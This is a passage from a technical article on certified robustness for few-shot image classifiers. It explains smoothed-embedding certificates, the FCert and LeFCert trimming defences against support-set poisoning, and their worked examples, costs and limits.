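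| CAN | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.8% |

The choice of filter matters. A median filter, which smooths neighbouring pixels, also did well, scoring 92.9% or more for the prototypical network. Reducing the number of brightness levels was unreliable and scored below 50% for the same network.

The method cannot work with one example per class, because setting that image aside leaves nothing to compare it with. With five, it works less well if the attacker perturbs only one of them, because in one split out of five the perturbed image is the one set aside and the filter acts only on clean images. Tan and colleagues suggest averaging over several splits to reduce this problem. They also found that perturbing a single image made the attack much less effective, as expected from the v/K calculation.

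These attackers had full access to the classifier, but they optimised their perturbations only to cause misclassification, not to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could also penalise the change in scores that the detector measures, by computing gradients through the autoencoder. The AUROC figures could be much lower under such an attack.

The detector would probably also miss the harmful support sets that Agarwal and colleagues found, because those images contain no perturbation for a filter to remove. A provable limit on the damage would not require detecting the attack. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who can change up to a fixed number of support images, or their labels, in any way.

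## What can be guaranteed about a prediction

An unsuccessful attack does not prove that a classifier is safe. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes a particular prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of queries that are classified correctly and have a certificate. It is a lower bound on accuracy against the worst perturbation within that limit, and the robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound.

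### Averaging features over random noise

Suppose a query's features are a distance γ from the nearest boundary between classes, and a pixel change of length 1 can move them by at most L. Then no perturbation shorter than γ/L can change the prediction. The certified radius that Wang and colleagues derived for Mahalanobis distances has the same form, but it applies to classifiers that compare inputs directly. L is hard to find for a classifier with an encoder, because an ordinary deep network has no useful limit on how fast its features can change.

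Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, create such a limit by averaging. Their encoder f scales every feature vector to length 1. For a query x, they add Gaussian noise e with standard deviation σ to the pixel values, many times over, and average the resulting features:

g(x) = E[f(x + e)]

Two similar images produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their averages must also be similar. More precisely, if the image moves in a direction v of length 1, g changes at the rate E[f(x + e)(e·v)]/σ². Since f has length 1, this rate is at most E|e·v|/σ². The product e·v is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and its average absolute value is σ√(2/π). Therefore

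L = √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80/σ

This holds for any encoder, however it was trained. More noise makes L smaller but also hides more of the image, which usually brings the averaged features closer to the boundary.

The distance to the boundary between the nearest prototype c₁ and a rival c₂ is

γ = (‖g(x) − c₂‖² − ‖g(x) − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖)

The numerator is the query's margin. Pautov and colleagues print the formula with ‖c₂ − c₁‖² in the denominator, but their proof gives the version above. The printed version cannot be a distance, because doubling every feature would leave it unchanged. It overstates the certified radius whenever the two prototypes are less than 1 apart.

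### A worked example

Suppose two prototypes are 0.8 apart, the squared distances from the averaged query features to them are 0.30 and 0.50, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. The distance to the boundary is γ = 0.20/(2 × 0.8) = 0.125, and L is about 3.19. The certified radius is 0.125/3.19, or about 0.039. The printed formula gives 0.049.

With more than two classes, a valid certificate has to use the smallest γ over all the other prototypes. Pautov and colleagues consider only the second-nearest prototype, but another prototype's boundary may be closer to the query. Suppose a third prototype is slightly further from the query than the second, at a squared distance of 0.52, but is 1.2 away from the nearest prototype. Its boundary is 0.22/(2 × 1.2) ≈ 0.092 away from the query, so the radius falls to 0.029.

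The number of examples per class affects γ but not L. Estimation error tends to push prototypes apart without raising the average margin, which makes γ smaller. If the true means are 0.8 apart and the error adds 0.36 to the squared distance between prototypes with one example per class, it adds about 0.07 with five. A query with a margin of 0.20 then has a certified radius of 0.031 with one example, 0.037 with five and 0.039 with exact means. In this example, estimating the means more accurately increases the radius slightly, but L keeps it small.

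### Comparison with the attack budgets

The radius is a Euclidean length measured over all the pixel values, while ε limits each value separately. Changing all 21,168 values of an 84 × 84 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length √21,168 × 8/255 ≈ 4.6, more than 100 times the example's radius of 0.039. That radius covers a change of one grey level in up to 99 values, or about 0.07 grey levels in all of them.

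The certificate does not cover perturbations outside the radius, though these may also fail to change the prediction. The radius also has an upper limit that holds for any encoder. In a one-shot task, the prototypes have length 1 and the averaged features have length at most 1, so γ cannot exceed 1 and the radius cannot exceed about 1.25σ. With several examples per class, averaging can shorten the prototypes, but γ is still at most 2 and the radius at most about 2.5σ.

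Pautov and colleagues use σ = 1 by default, so the largest possible radius is about 1.25 with one example per class and 2.5 with five. Certified accuracy at a length of 4.6 is therefore zero on miniImageNet. On the smaller images of CIFAR-FS, the 8/255 budget corresponds to a length of 1.7, which still exceeds the one-shot maximum. Certifying a length of 4.6 with one example per class would require a σ of at least 3.6, several times the difference between a black pixel and a white one.

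### Results and cost

Pautov and colleagues tested a prototypical network with a four-layer encoder on 500 images each from miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS and the CUB bird photographs. They report certified accuracy only as curves. Adding noise to the training images made the smoothed classifier more robust in their attack tests.

They also attacked the smoothed classifier with FGSM and 20-step PGD. PGD lowered accuracy more, especially at larger budgets, but they still considered the accuracy good. Each PGD step was one twentieth the size of the FGSM step, so the attack could use its full budget only if it never changed direction. The usual PGD test takes larger steps relative to the budget and would probably have lowered accuracy further.

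The certificate relies on a random sample of noise patterns because no computer can average over all of them. By default, the method starts with 1,000 noisy copies of the query, and it needs a second, independent set to estimate the squared distances without bias. It computes a confidence interval for the distance to each prototype and adds copies until the nearest prototype is clear. It abstains if 500,000 copies are not enough.

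This method needs at least 2,000 encoder evaluations per query, compared with one for an ordinary classifier. On one graphics card, certifying a bird photograph took 0.04 seconds on average with a sample-size setting of 1,000 and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. The method failed to certify between 1.2% and 3.8% of the images, depending on the dataset, the number of examples and the confidence level. With five classes and the default confidence level, the chance that sampling error produces a wrong certificate is at most about 0.6%.

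A later paper, *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* by Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, replaces the limit L with a more exact calculation. It treats voice recognition as a few-shot task in which each speaker's prototype comes from one, five or ten recordings. For prototypes of length 1, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(½ + γ/2), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

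In the worked example, this also gives about 0.039, assuming prototypes of length 1. The gain appears further from the boundary, because the averaged features can move at the full rate L only near it. With γ = 0.8, the radius is 0.32 instead of 0.25. Korzh and colleagues report better certified accuracy than the earlier method on recordings of celebrities' voices. They also check only the two nearest prototypes, so their method needs the same correction for other rivals.

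### Trimming the distances to support images

Smoothing the query's features gives no protection against support poisoning, because the certificate takes the prototypes as given. Even with every feature vector scaled to length 1, one poisoned image out of K can move its class's prototype by up to 2/K, or 0.4 with five examples. *FCert* proposes a classifier, also called FCert, that limits this damage by discarding extreme distances:

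1. Measure the distance from the query to each of the K support images of a class.
2. Sort the distances and discard the K′ smallest and the K′ largest.
3. Average the rest to get the class's score.
4. Choose the class with the lowest score.

By default, K′ is (K − 1)/2, rounded down. So with five examples, FCert discards the two smallest and two largest distances and uses only the median.

Suppose a query's distances to the five support images of its own class are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its distances to the five images of a rival class are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. If an attacker replaces the nearest image of the query's own class with one at a distance of 100, the average distance to that class rises from 3 to 22.8. The median rises only from 3 to 4, and moving the image even further away doesn't change it.

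The attacker does most damage by replacing the nearest images of the query's own class with distant ones, and the most distant images of the rival class with near ones. Each replacement shifts the median by one place in the original order. The prediction is certain to hold if the own class's highest possible score is still below the rival's lowest:

| Poisoned, own class | Poisoned, rival class | Highest score, own class | Lowest score, rival class | Guaranteed |
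|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | No |

The prediction therefore withstands any two poisoned images in total, but not two in each class. *FCert* calls the first case a group attack and the second an individual attack. The paper also proves that the guarantee is tight, meaning that with one more poisoned image than the certified number, some attack can change the prediction or produce a tie. The attacker can raise the score of the query's own class as far as possible simply by replacing the class's support images nearest the query with copies of the most distant one.

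The guarantee covers at most K′ poisoned images per class, which is two with 5 examples, four with 10 and seven with 15. With one example, there is nothing to trim, so an attacker who replaces it can set the distance to any value and no prediction has a guarantee. Two examples also give no guarantee, because trimming cannot identify which of two conflicting images is poisoned. This kind of certificate therefore requires more examples, although they may do little to protect against query attacks.

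In one experiment, accuracy fell sharply when the attacker exceeded the limit. The experiment used CUB tasks with 15 classes and 15 examples per class, and FCert discarded the five smallest and five largest distances. Accuracy was 98.0% with no poisoned images. Under an actual attack, it was 94.0% with four poisoned images in each class, 53.6% with six, and zero with eight, which is a majority of the 15.

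Trimming adds almost no computation. With the CLIP encoder, FCert took about 8 milliseconds per query, slightly less than a prototypical network. Bagging, an older certified defence that takes a vote among 1,000 classifiers built from random subsets of the support set, took about 300 milliseconds.

### Adding the class names

FCert ignores the text half of models such as CLIP. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* adds it in a classifier called LeFCert, which compares the query with a text vector t for each class name as well as with the support images. The score of a class is

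(sum of the trimmed distances to its support images) + λ · q̄ · d(query, t)

Here d is the distance from the query to the class's text vector, and q̄ is the trimmed average distance from the support images to that vector. A poisoned support image cannot change d, and trimming limits its effect on the other two quantities.

The paper's stated aim is to give the text more weight when the support images match the class name. Its initial formula, which uses similarities, does this. The final version uses distances instead, so a close match lowers q̄ and gives the text less weight.

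The table gives certified accuracy with CLIP in five-way ten-shot tasks, by the total number of poisoned images among the 50 support images. Each figure comes from only 50 queries, so one query changes it by two percentage points.

| Images | Classifier | None poisoned | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
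| tieredImageNet | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |
| CUB | FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |
| CUB | LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% |

Certified accuracy drops to zero at five poisoned images because the attacker could put all five in one class. Trimming removes only the four smallest and four largest distances, so a poisoned image could then affect the average.

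It is unclear how much of LeFCert's advantage comes from combining text with images. With ten examples per class, trimming leaves two image distances, each with a weight of 1, while the text distance has a weight of 25q̄ at the default setting. The text outweighs the images when q̄ is above 0.08. Support poisoning would not affect a classifier that used only the class names, so its certified accuracy would equal its clean accuracy for any number of poisoned images. The three rival methods in the main comparison all ignore the text, so the comparison does not show whether LeFCert improves on a text-only classifier.

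These certificates are also pessimistic when one support set is used for many queries. They assume that the attacker can poison different images for each query, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all queries. A variant, LeFCert-C, finds the division of poisoned images among the classes that removes the guarantee from the most queries. In a separate test with 500 tieredImageNet queries and four poisoned images, LeFCert-C raised certified accuracy from 71% to 85%, while FCert reached 49%.

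### Limiting both the number and the size of the changes

Two other variants certify some predictions even when more than four images are poisoned, but only against a weaker attacker, who can change each image by a Euclidean length of at most 0.1. LeFCert-L averages the encoder's features over noisy copies of each image (σ = 1), so by Pautov and colleagues' limit, a poisoned image's features can move by at most 0.08. LeFCert-LD also uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove noise from each copy before encoding it.

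On tieredImageNet, the certified accuracies were:

| Classifier | None poisoned | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeFCert-L | 84% | 66% | 42% | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| LeFCert-LD | 96% | 94% | 74% | 62% | 48% | 28% |

The noise lowers clean accuracy from 98% with plain LeFCert to 84%, and denoising recovers most of the loss. The limit of 0.1 is very strict, since a budget of 8/255 on the 224 × 224 images in this test allows a perturbation of length about 12, some 120 times as much. Denoising is slow. LeFCert-LD took 3,678 seconds for 50 queries, compared with 51 seconds for LeFCert-L and about five for plain LeFCert.

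### Which inputs must be clean

Each certificate covers changes to one kind of input and assumes that the others are clean:

| Certificate | What the attacker may change | What must be clean |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed embeddings | The query, within the certified radius | Encoder and all support images |
| FCert | A limited number of support images and their labels, in any way | Encoder, query and remaining support images |
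| LeFCert | The same as for FCert | The same as for FCert, plus the class names and text encoder |
| LeFCert-L and LeFCert-LD | A limited number of support images, each by a length of at most 0.1 | The same as for LeFCert |

FCert and LeFCert give no protection against the FGSM and PGD attacks on queries, because perturbing the query can change its distance to every support image. All of these methods also assume a trustworthy encoder. *FCert* acknowledges that attackers can tamper with the data used to train large encoders, but leaves that case to future work.

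It also suggests combining trimming with a certificate for perturbed queries. One way would be to measure plain Euclidean distances with a smoothed encoder. A query perturbation of length r could then change each distance, and therefore each trimmed average, by at most Lr. The prediction would withstand both attacks if the own class's highest possible score under poisoning were more than 2Lr below the rival's lowest. With noise of 0.25 and a gap of 0.1 between those scores, the combined guarantee would cover query perturbations of length up to about 0.016.
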